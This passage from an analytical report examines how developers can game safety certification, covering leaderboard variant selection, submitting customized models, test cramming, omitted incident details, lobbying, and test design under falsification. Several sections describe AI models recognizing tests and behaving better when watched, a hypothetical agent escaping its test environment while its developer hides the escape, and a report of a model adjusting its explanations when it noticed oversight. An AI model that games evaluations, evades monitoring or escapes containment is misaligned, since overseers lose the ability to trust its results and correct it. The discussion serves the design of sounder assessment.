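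LMArena's better argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so any gain from luck fades. By its own analysis, private testing of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks towards zero as more votes come in. It also objects that the size of the gain in the study's simulation depends on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. The study's own figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The direction of the bias is much better established than its size. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

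The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says its rules had been public since March 2024 and any company could test as many variants as the system had room for.

Some of the gain may be genuine, because variants differ and private testing helps a company find its best one. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, still thinks the practice is harmful. If companies can submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner, they benefit from gaming the leaderboard, and the public never sees the scores that would show how often they fail.

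Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently and private variants limited, for example to three at a time. LMArena planned a milder remedy for companies that had tested more than 10 models in parallel. It would mark the winning model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

Both remedies would help in certification, where an assessor usually tests only once, so later tests would not correct a lucky pass. If Northfell has to register each attempt before it starts, readers can see that the model passed one time in five. If the assessor retests the chosen variant with new questions, a model that passed by luck has only a 20% chance of passing again. With five variants, this retest reduces Northfell's overall chance of a false pass from 67% to about 13%.

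### Submitting a different version

A further problem with Meta's entry on the same leaderboard came to light in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a model labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second, behind a Google model. Many people assumed it was the model Meta was releasing, but when they tried the released version, they noticed that it lacked the leaderboard entry's expressive, emoji-filled style.

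LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge them. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the entry consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to optimize for human preference. The released version did far worse when LMArena added it, ranking 32nd according to a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

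In Meta's defense, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the model's name included the word "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models. But the name did not indicate that the result didn't apply to the model readers could download.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in the company's language models since the original Llama, so he may have known this only second-hand.

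A safety assessor that accepted evidence of this kind could certify a model that doesn't exist. Suppose one Northfell variant refuses every request about weapons but also refuses half of the harmless questions from customers, while another is pleasant to use but much less careful. Northfell could submit the first for the safety tests and the second for the usefulness tests. Each result would be correct, but no customer could get a model that achieved both.

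The obvious protection is to test the product that customers use. LMArena's policy, as updated in September 2025, allows only generally available models on its leaderboard. An assessor that reviews a model before its release can't do this, but it can keep a digital fingerprint of the file it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the file the company releases. It would still need to test the finished product, because a company can change the filters around a model without changing the model itself.

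Llama 4's users noticed the difference within days because they could see it in almost every answer. A safety difference could take much longer to notice. Very few customers would ever discover that Northfell had submitted a version with a stricter filter against biological weapons.

### Preparing for known questions

China makes companies test their chatbots before public launch. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a test of 2,000 questions that testers must update at least once a month. A chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of the prompts designed to draw out forbidden content.

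The test mainly covers political content. Keegan, in *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance*, gives the Tiananmen Square massacre and human rights violations as examples of forbidden topics. An earlier Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, said that companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions their models would decline to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Passing is therefore better evidence of a chatbot's obedience to the censors than of whether it could help with a cyberattack. Companies prepare much as students cram for an exam, and specialized agencies now help them pass.

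The government encourages at least some of this preparation. The national standard for these services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), suggests that a company build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and test again after every update. The standard also requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's output to be free of 31 listed types of risk. The chatbot can't simply refuse everything, because the standard requires it to answer all questions that are not obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal content.

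This kind of preparation is harmless if the model learns the general rule. It becomes gaming if the model learns only the questions. Suppose a chatbot refuses every forbidden question it has practised on but only 60% of unfamiliar ones. If a share *k* of the questions is familiar, its refusal rate is

*k* + 0.6(1 − *k*).

The chatbot reaches the 95% needed to pass if seven in eight questions are familiar. If the testers replace a fifth of the questions, it refuses only 92% and fails. Monthly updates can therefore work, but only if they change enough of the test. A regulator could also report the scores on old and new questions separately. If a chatbot refused 100% of the old questions and 60% of the new ones, the gap would show that it had been prepared for the old ones.

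An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how narrow such learning can be. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data, varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised that share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a company could climb the leaderboard in the same way. Many safety tests are also fixed sets of questions, however, so this objection offers assessors little reassurance.

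Preparation can also teach a model the style of a test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may learn the format and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena at the expense of more general ability. New questions in the same style would not reveal this, so the assessor would also have to change the format, for example by putting a dangerous request in the middle of a long, tedious programming task.

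It is hard to say how Chinese chatbots behave after they pass the test. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that in one three-month period the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful. That suggests the test doesn't stop everything, although some of the material may have come from models that had never taken it.

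### Withholding what went wrong

A company can also mislead a regulator by giving a true account that stops too early. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it video only up to the initial stop and did not mention the dragging that followed. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Later that month, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid state and federal penalties, some of them for reports that left out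 the dragging.

Without the missing seconds, an official could reasonably have concluded that Cruise's software had coped fairly well with somebody else's mistake. A human driver had caused the first collision, and a careful person at the wheel of the taxi might not have avoided the second. But the missing seconds showed the taxi driving off with the pedestrian under it, which hardly any human driver would have done.

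Two agencies discovered the omission by comparing what they knew. A rule requiring companies to automatically send the complete recording, including a fixed amount of time before and after the crash, would probably have prevented it. The dispute over what Cruise's staff had played in the meeting would also have mattered much less.

An AI developer could do the same with an incident report. Northfell might tell its assessor that an AI agent tried to break out of its test environment and that a filter stopped it, but leave out that the agent escaped by another route an hour later. The assessor should ask for the agent's full log, including the hours after Northfell considers the incident over. It should also ask a senior manager to state in writing that the company has left out nothing important, so that if the statement is false, the manager can't claim that nobody asked.

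### Products that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but let the cars emit far more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and in 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

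Testing the version that customers bought would not have helped, because it was the same car as the one tested. More independent testers might not have helped either. In the United States, carmakers do most of the emissions testing at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits their data and runs some tests itself. But the software responded to the test conditions, so an honest government laboratory using the standard procedure would have got the same clean result. A road test would have exposed the cheating, unless the software could detect that test too.

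An AI model may behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to deceive. Developers train a model by rewarding good behaviour in artificial situations, many of which resemble safety tests. The model may learn to behave well in general, or only in situations like these. Developers then tend to release the version with the best scores, which could be the one that is best at recognizing tests. A company can therefore report everything honestly and still get a false pass.

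OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, show why this is becoming harder to rule out. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes in one internal test of how models use computers fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. When OpenAI tested whether the model could escape oversight, Astra started to notice it was being observed and adjusted its explanations. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

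A drop like the one from 18.8% to 3.4% could come from better behaviour, from better recognition of tests, or from some of each. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of its tests. It misbehaves in 1% of those and in 13% of the ones it takes for ordinary work. Its measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 13% = 3.4%.

In ordinary use, where there are no tests to recognize, the rate would be 13%. These numbers are invented to match the published figure, and there is no evidence that Astra's improvement on that test happened this way. They show only that a measured rate of 3.4% is compatible with a true rate almost four times as high.

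An assessor can look for such a gap by making the tests more realistic in stages. If misbehaviour stays at 3.4% as the tests come to resemble ordinary work, the figure is probably sound. If it climbs to 8%, the assessor should treat even that as a minimum, because the model may still recognize some of the tests. The assessor can also compare its results with a sample of real use, although serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in the sample.

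### Designing a test that applicants will try to fake

An assessor that expects applicants to fake their evidence can design the test with this in mind. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out how best to do this in *Test Design under Falsification*.

In their model, the test is supposed to measure each applicant's true quality, but the applicant can secretly change what goes into the test to get a higher result. The economists' examples include carmakers with software like Volkswagen's, banks that hide assets from regulators, and teachers who coach pupils for an exam. The applicant cannot change how the test works or bribe the tester. The losses from faking grow as the fake gets further from the truth, and may include expected fines, damage to the applicant's reputation, or the expense of the deception itself.

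One of the paper's examples can be applied to a group of AI developers. Their true safety scores are spread evenly between −3 and 2, and a developer meets the standard if its score is 0 or more, so 40% are safe. A certificate is worth 1 to every developer. Raising the measured score by *d* costs γ*d*/(1 + *d*), where γ sets how expensive faking is.

Suppose γ is 2 and the assessor passes every developer with a measured score of at least 0. A developer with a true score of −0.5 can reach the pass mark for about 0.67, which is less than the certificate is worth. Every developer with a true score between −1 and 0 will therefore fake a passing score, and one in three certificates will be false.

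The assessor can prevent this by raising the pass mark to 1. A developer with a true score of exactly 0 would then have to spend 1, the whole value of the certificate, to reach the mark. Unsafe developers, who score below 0, would have to spend more than the certificate is worth, so they give up. Safe developers with scores between 0 and 1 exaggerate enough to reach the mark, so all safe developers pass. Every decision is then correct because the assessor has deliberately set the mark too high, to allow for the safe developers' exaggeration.

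Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", and they prove that the best test always involves some of it. A safe developer with a true score of 0.5 spends two-thirds of the certificate's value on exaggerating a record that already deserved to pass, and it would fail if it refused to exaggerate.

If γ is below 1.5, faking is easy enough that some unsafe developers would gain by faking even the highest possible score, 2, and the assessor can no longer avoid mistakes. The best test then reserves the highest chance of passing for a score of 2 and gives some developers with lower scores a small chance. This certifies a few unsafe developers but keeps many more from cheating. At a γ of 1.3, for example, faking a perfect score would use up 0.87 of the value of passing for a developer just below the standard, leaving a gain of 0.13. The test gives that developer a 13% chance of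 passing if it doesn't fake, so it has nothing to gain by faking.

If γ is below 1.25, the assessor must also fail some developers with perfect measured scores, because otherwise the prize would attract very unsafe developers. The paper's formulas give these results for this example.

| Cost of faking (γ) | Measured score with the best chance | Safe developers that pass | Unsafe developers that pass | Certificates that are false |
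|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 1.8% | 6.5% |

As faking gets easier or less risky, the assessor protects the value of certificates mainly by issuing fewer. At a γ of 0.5, it turns away most of the safe developers. When faking takes no effort and carries no penalty, the assessor learns nothing from the test. A heavier penalty for faking raises γ, and at a γ of 2, up from 1, the assessor no longer certifies unsafe developers or turns away safe ones.

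A government could hardly adopt the low-cost versions of this test as they stand. It would have to tell a developer with a perfect score that it had been refused certification by lottery, and explain after an accident why it had knowingly certified a developer that scored below the standard. The test's designer also needs to know roughly what faking costs, which is difficult when the methods are new. The model also assumes that each developer's safety is fixed, whereas a higher pass mark might persuade a real developer to spend money on becoming safer rather than on exaggerating its safety.

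Raising the pass mark is more practical. If an assessor expects developers to exaggerate by about two weeks of testing, it can require six weeks when it thinks four would be enough. Honest developers would do two extra weeks of tests, and the rest would have to exaggerate more.

### If the assessor can detect the faking

Detection helps most when faking takes little effort or money. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a test should have more than two grades when the assessor can see exactly how much an applicant has faked.

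Suppose a company submits 100 products, 30 of them safe, and can disguise unsafe ones as safe at no cost. The benefit of approving a safe product equals the harm of approving an unsafe one. The test has three grades.

| | Clear pass | Borderline | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 safe products | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 unsafe products | 0 | 10 | 60 |

The borderline group is half safe, so the assessor is just willing to approve it, and an honest company gets 40 approvals. If the company disguises any unsafe products, more unsafe products end up in the borderline group. The assessor sees this and rejects the whole group. The company can still get approvals from the clear passes, but if it disguises more than 30 products, most of the clear passes are unsafe and the assessor rejects those too. Cheating gets the company at most 40 approvals, the same number an honest company gets.

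This test still approves 10 unsafe products, but without detection the assessor would have learned nothing. Tests with more grades can do better. In the version of the model with two types of applicant, the best test gives the assessor at least half the benefit of perfect information, even when faking is free.

The assessor would make no mistakes if it could commit to rejecting every applicant it caught faking. That commitment may be hard to keep, since officials who hesitate to withdraw a certificate from a company with many customers may also hesitate to reject an applicant for faking. The three-grade test requires less resolve, because once the company has cheated, the assessor would want to reject the borderline products anyway.

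Real detection is much less complete than in the theoretical model, and this matters most when AI models recognize tests on their own. The company spends nothing on that kind of faking and may not know about it, so a heavier penalty would not make it more expensive. A penalty could still give the company a reason to look for it. Otherwise, the assessor has to measure the gap between the AI model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, and mark down its results by that amount.

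## Lobbying over standards, assessors and exemptions

A developer that fakes its evidence risks losing its certificate if caught. If it instead persuades legislators or officials to change the scheme, it can pass honestly without becoming any safer. Penalties for faking don't deter lobbying, because lobbying is legal. Northfell, the invented developer in the earlier example, spent $40 million to earn a certificate worth $100 million. Suppose it also spends $3 million on lobbying that has an even chance of cutting the cost of compliance to $10 million. It then gains $72 million on average, compared with $60 million from complying with the original standard and $55 million from faking with a 20% chance of discovery.

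### Four ways to change the scheme

Northfell could first lobby over the wording of the standard. If a draft requires two weeks of tests for a model's ability to help with biological weapons, Northfell could ask for "testing appropriate to the model's risk" instead. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a reasonable case for flexibility, praising the federal FRONTIER Act for licensing assessors to judge a developer's precautions instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices change. Somebody still has to decide how much testing is enough, so under a flexible law Northfell can lobby the officials who approve the assessors' methods, probably with fewer people watching than in Congress.

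A developer could also try to influence who may assess its systems. It might persuade officials to let consultants review systems they helped build, or to require qualifications that only a few friendly firms have.

Exemptions may matter even more, because an exempt company doesn't have to pass anything. FRONTIER's top tier covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The upper tiers apply only to companies that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI over three years but earned only $40 million would escape both the annual audit and the review by a licensed assessor, however dangerous its models were. The sponsors want the thresholds to spare small companies. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative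 Scott Franklin says that they let smaller innovators build technology rather than deal with red tape. That reasoning makes much more sense for a start-up with ten employees than for a laboratory with $20 billion.

Finally, Northfell could accept a strict standard and a strict assessor if failing had no consequences. FRONTIER sets no penalty for an adverse finding alone. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

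### Expertise or a weaker test

Officials can't write a good standard without talking to developers. Northfell's engineers may know that a mandatory test has broken questions, or that the law requires logs nobody can produce. But a company can describe both a useful correction and a harmful loophole as the removal of an unnecessary burden.

Suppose again that 60 of 100 applicants are safe. A test passes 80% of the safe ones, because some of its questions are faulty, and 20% of the unsafe ones. Fixing the questions raises the pass rate of safe applicants to 95% and doesn't change the rate for unsafe ones. The number of certificates rises from 56 to 65, and the share of false certificates falls from 14% to 12%. Suppose a developer then persuades officials to drop the hardest questions as well, and 50% of unsafe applicants pass. The number of certificates rises to 77, and 26% of them are false.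 Both changes produce more certificates, so officials can't tell from the pass rate alone which one weakened the test.

Officials can check whether a proposed change would weaken a test by trying the old and new versions on models with known faults, such as copies with their safeguards deliberately removed. If more of these models pass the new version, it is weaker. A company's claim that a test is unworkable is more credible if the company proposes another way to catch the same fault than if it only wants the test removed. Officials can also check whether independent specialists agree with the company, and whether it says the same thing in private meetings as in public.

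### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 was about occupational therapy until March 2025, when Senator Jerry McNerney replaced its contents with a plan for certifying AI (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2025). The Attorney General would designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If a certified model injured somebody, the certificate would be a complete defence against a claim for damages unless the misconduct was intentional.

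Fathom sponsored the bill, which in California means that it was the outside group promoting it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to become certifiers. It was helping to design a market that it hoped to enter. Legislators had good reason to look closely at the rules on who could become a certifier, although Fathom's interest doesn't make its arguments wrong.

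Those rules were weak because an applicant would have audited its own independence, and the Attorney General could not have changed the applicant's plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. A company using a certified model might avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about them could make its misconduct look intentional.

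The 21 individuals who supported the bill included academics and civil-society experts, who argued that independent experts could update standards faster than an agency could. Consumer and business groups both opposed it. The Consumer Attorneys of California said that courts could already take a company's compliance with good standards into account, so injured people should not lose their rights if the standards were bad. A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute feared that developers would take less care once they were immune. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use existing international standards and worried that industry would have too little say. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise.

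McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. Under the May 2025 version, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but a plaintiff could overturn the presumption with evidence. The Attorney General would also write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest, including those involving donors. The judiciary committee passed the bill 10–0, but the appropriations committee held it on 23 May, according to the bill history on Open States.

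When the bill returned in January 2026, it still provided for certification, but the provisions listed in the Senate's floor analysis no longer included any protection in lawsuits. The analysis doesn't explain the change. Pressure from developers is an unlikely explanation, because consumer groups had directly asked for this change, while the business groups' quoted objections in 2025 were about other things. TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives", which was true because the legal protection had been the main incentive.

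By June 2026, a seven-member state commission was to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for developers that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records several groups' positions. Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the members, and it got two seats. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry. TechNet objected that states were creating conflicting rules.

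The committee also agreed to changes that it attributed only to stakeholder feedback, so the analysis doesn't show who asked for them. One replaced the president of the state accountancy board, or a designee, with an accountant representing the profession. Another added the clause, still in the law, that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in court.

The signed law has no commission and sets no standards for developers. According to the text on GovBuddy, it requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives industry the input that TechNet wanted in 2025. LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026) records a 67–6 vote in the Assembly and no votes against in the Senate.

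| Version | What it would have done | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers; near-complete immunity for injuries caused by certified models | Fathom; 21 individuals | Business groups and TechNet; consumer lawyers; children's and technology-accountability groups |
| May 2025 | Private certifiers; a presumption of reasonable care that plaintiffs could rebut | No new list | No new list |
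| January 2026 | State commission designates certifiers; no protection in court | Fathom; 21 individuals | Mostly the same groups, plus the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Abundance Institute |
| June 2026 | State commission writes two tiers of voluntary standards | Fathom; Omidyar Network; several safety, privacy and children's groups | TechNet and a local business group; the Chamber of Commerce unless amended |
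| Signed, September 2026 | State agency designates assessors; no certificate | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | Six votes in the Assembly |

The two developers endorsed the bills late. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and its companion bill in August, and OpenAI did so hours before the governor signed them. OpenAI's public support therefore came after the legislature had finished the text. Developers may have influenced earlier drafts in private, but the drafting history alone doesn't show it. The developers also lost the benefit that would have been most valuable to them, which is hard to explain if industry controlled the process.

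More suspiciously, two other California bills, SB 53 on safety frameworks and SB 243 on companion chatbots, lost their requirements for outside audits before they became law. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* says that some of the industry's largest names spent millions in a last effort against SB 53. The spending shows how much they disliked the bill, but not that it led to the removal of the audit requirement.

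In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, four business groups resisted audits on the more respectable ground that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and auditors had no common standards. They were largely right, but they were opposing AB 1405, a bill to create a state register of AI auditors. An industry that opposes audits because there are no qualified auditors, and also opposes a system for identifying them, should at least say what system it would accept. The groups did list conditions, including professional credentials, confidentiality and consequences for misconduct. Legislators could have used these to test whether the groups would drop their opposition once the conditions were met.

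### What companies say about the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI publicly supports the part of FRONTIER that would require the largest developers to use licensed assessors. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters in September that the company had told one of the bill's sponsors "we can support it", according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Politico described this as OpenAI's first support for a specific federal requirement of outside review, though the company did not endorse the whole bill. The article's headline says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also support compulsory audits, but the article quotes only OpenAI on the FRONTIER provision.

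In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to require outside testing eventually but said it was too early to know what the standard should be. By June 2026 it wanted compulsory testing and a power to block dangerous releases. Its published framework would let evaluators say publicly whether they disagreed with a developer's risk report. It also suggests paying evaluators from government or pooled funds so that they don't depend on any one company.

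The supporters quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* are mostly researchers and advocacy groups, and none is a frontier developer. Some, such as Fathom and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promote outside verification. The institute asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements were ready. NetChoice, a technology trade group, criticized the June draft that preceded FRONTIER. Its policy director says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets.

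In federal lobbying disclosures, companies and lobbying firms report every quarter how much money was involved, which issues and bills the lobbyists worked on, and which parts of the government they contacted, but they don't have to report which side they took. A company that wanted tougher audits could file nearly the same report as one that wanted none. A trade association can also oppose a bill while its members avoid taking a position under their own names.

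### Sincere support or a barrier to rivals

The companies may mean what they say. Their staff have seen the risks firsthand, and a careful company may need a rule that prevents less careful competitors from undercutting it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo sees disclosure and third-party audits as an area where large developers and safety advocates already agree. Anthropic's proposal for pooled funding would also reduce its influence over its assessors, which a company seeking only an easy pass would be unlikely to want.

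Audit fees are a weak explanation for OpenAI's support of FRONTIER. Large companies can more easily afford them, since a $1 million audit costs 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and 2% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. But under FRONTIER, the smaller company would need an audit only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so it could easily pay. The bill would burden the leaders more than their rivals, because the licensed assessors would review only the very largest companies.

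Replacing state laws is a more plausible commercial motive. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law described preemption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the scheme would depend on. A developer could gain overall from a modest federal audit if the law requiring it also removed stricter rules in several states.

If developers stopped supporting compulsory assessment when a federal bill kept stronger state laws in place, they probably wanted preemption more than audits. Continued support would make that cynical explanation less likely. However, their motives matter less than the effect of their proposals. A company might propose an excellent test to embarrass a careless competitor, or propose in good faith a test that only suits its own methods.

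### How influence works

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry could capture policy, meaning steer it away from the public interest. The most common answer, given in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems officials consider. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Seven experts mentioned that officials may defer to prestigious companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

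The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Agenda-setting could be especially effective in a certification scheme. If officials spend a year discussing how to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, they may write a good test but never ask whether a company can secretly train another model.

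The study is better at identifying ways to exert influence than at measuring their effects. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, but that doesn't mean it works more often than advocacy or that it changed any particular law. Two older certification systems show more clearly what can happen.

### Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its design checks to employees of aircraft makers, who are paid by the makers. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily replace them. In March 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

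Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA delegated much of the assessment of this software to Boeing. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The agency approved the aircraft in 2017. Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

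The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had lobbied for provisions that encouraged the FAA to delegate more of its certification work and made it harder for officials to take that work back. President Trump signed them into law a few weeks before the first 737 MAX crash. The law came more than a year after the MAX was approved, so it can't have caused the faulty certification, but Boeing was trying to widen delegation before the public knew how badly the existing arrangement had worked.

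In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had also deceived the FAA about the software, which is easier to do when an agency relies on a company for most of its knowledge. Congress had partly reversed course in December 2020, requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and forbidding managers to interfere with them. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it let a developer's staff judge safeguards that only they understood.

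### Microsoft's government cloud

In the second case, a company did not need to change the rules. The US government uses a programme called FedRAMP to check the security of cloud services before authorizing them for federal agencies. Companies pay private assessors to examine their services, and FedRAMP's staff review the results.

ProPublica reported in 2026 on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, Microsoft's cloud for agencies and defence contractors with sensitive data. In 2020, the reviewers began asking for a detailed explanation of how Microsoft encrypted data as it moved through the system, and over several years they received what they considered incomplete answers. An internal report in late 2024 concluded that the reviewers lacked confidence in their assessment of the system's security because of the missing documentation. FedRAMP still authorized the service, with a warning to agencies,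 largely because it was already widely used across the government.

The reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure, which should have been enough to delay a certificate. But agencies could use the service while the review continued, and each year of delay made a refusal more disruptive. So Microsoft could gain from giving incomplete answers, whether or not it was stalling deliberately.

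A scheme for AI developers could avoid this by setting a deadline for evidence and limiting new government contracts until the developer provides it. Existing users could keep the model in the meantime.

### Remedies

The easiest protection is probably for an agency to publish every change a company proposes to the standard, the evidence for it, and the agency's reason for accepting or rejecting it. In California, the public can see that Encode asked for seats on the commission but not who asked for the clause on audits in court. The Chamber of Commerce itself wanted more formal procedures for the proposed standards, including public comment and judicial review. These would expose weak arguments, but they would also give companies with large legal departments more chances to delay.

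Limiting officials' moves to developers can reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but a complete ban could put specialists off public jobs, just as a similar ban could put them off working as private assessors. A narrower rule could let a former official do technical research at a developer but bar her for two years from lobbying her old agency or working on the company's certification. Officials could still be lenient in the hope of getting a research job, so the agency should also keep them from deciding cases about companies with which they are discussing work.

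Funding public staff would address the dependence that made Boeing so influential. This should take far fewer people than the FAA's figure of 10,000, because there are far fewer frontier developers than aircraft parts. If an agency hired 20 specialists for each of FRONTIER's roughly five very large developers, at $500,000 a year per specialist including overheads, it would spend $50 million a year. That is $10 million per developer, or about 0.3% of the annual AI spending of a company at the bill's threshold. A compulsory levy could pay for this without letting any developer negotiate its share. The staff could check a company's claim that a test was impossible, though politicians could still overrule them.

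FRONTIER already provides for a yearly study of the assessor market, and researchers outside the agency could look for signs of capture in it. They would learn little from comparing assessors' failure rates, because five developers reviewed twice a year produce only ten reports. If one report in five ought to be a fail, an assessor that writes four reports and makes no mistakes still has a 41% chance of failing nobody. Researchers would learn more by checking whether developers drop assessors after critical reports, how many staff move between developers and assessors, and whether independent re-checks find faults that the first assessor missed. They would need access to unpublished reports. They would also need funding that doesn't come from developers, because ten of the experts whom Wei and co-authors interviewed named academic research as another route for industry influence.

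## Whether certified organizations are safer

A company can stage its evidence or lobby for easy rules, but that doesn't mean most certified companies do. Other industries have issued safety and environmental certificates for decades, and researchers have compared organizations with and without them. The certified organizations were sometimes safer, sometimes about the same, and in at least one case worse.

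### Selection and improvement

Suppose that certified factories have 3 injuries a year for every 100 workers, while uncertified ones have 4.5. Certification may have lowered the rate by a third, but the difference could also come from selection, because factories that were already safe may have applied more often, knowing they could pass without much extra work. Selection can also make certified companies look less safe, if unsafe companies seek certificates as cover.

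Earlier records help to separate selection from improvement. Say that before certification the first group had 4 injuries per 100 workers and the second had 5. The certified factories then improved by 1 and the others by 0.5, perhaps because everybody was buying safer machines. The improvement that might be due to certification is the difference between the two:

(4 − 3) − (5 − 4.5) = 0.5.

The final gap was 1.5, so two-thirds of it existed before any factory had a certificate.

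Comparing changes in injury rates at certified and uncertified factories works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Researchers therefore try to match each certified factory with an uncertified one of the same size, in the same industry and with a similar injury record. The injury record matters because a factory that applies after an unusually bad year would probably have had a better next year anyway. Matching can't correct for differences nobody recorded. If a new safety director applies for a certificate and replaces the dangerous machines a month later, researchers will wrongly attribute the effect of her work to the certificate.

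A customer who only wants a safe supplier doesn't need to know whether certification made the supplier safer or safer suppliers were more likely to get certified. A government that wants fewer accidents needs certification to make organizations safer, although it can also benefit indirectly from learning which ones already are. Foster and Gutierrez (2016) used satellite estimates of local air quality to study Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a voluntary environmental certificate. Certification seemed to have little effect on the emissions of the plants that got it. But the authorities used it to decide which plants to inspect, and this better targeting reduced overall emissions.

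### Workplace injuries

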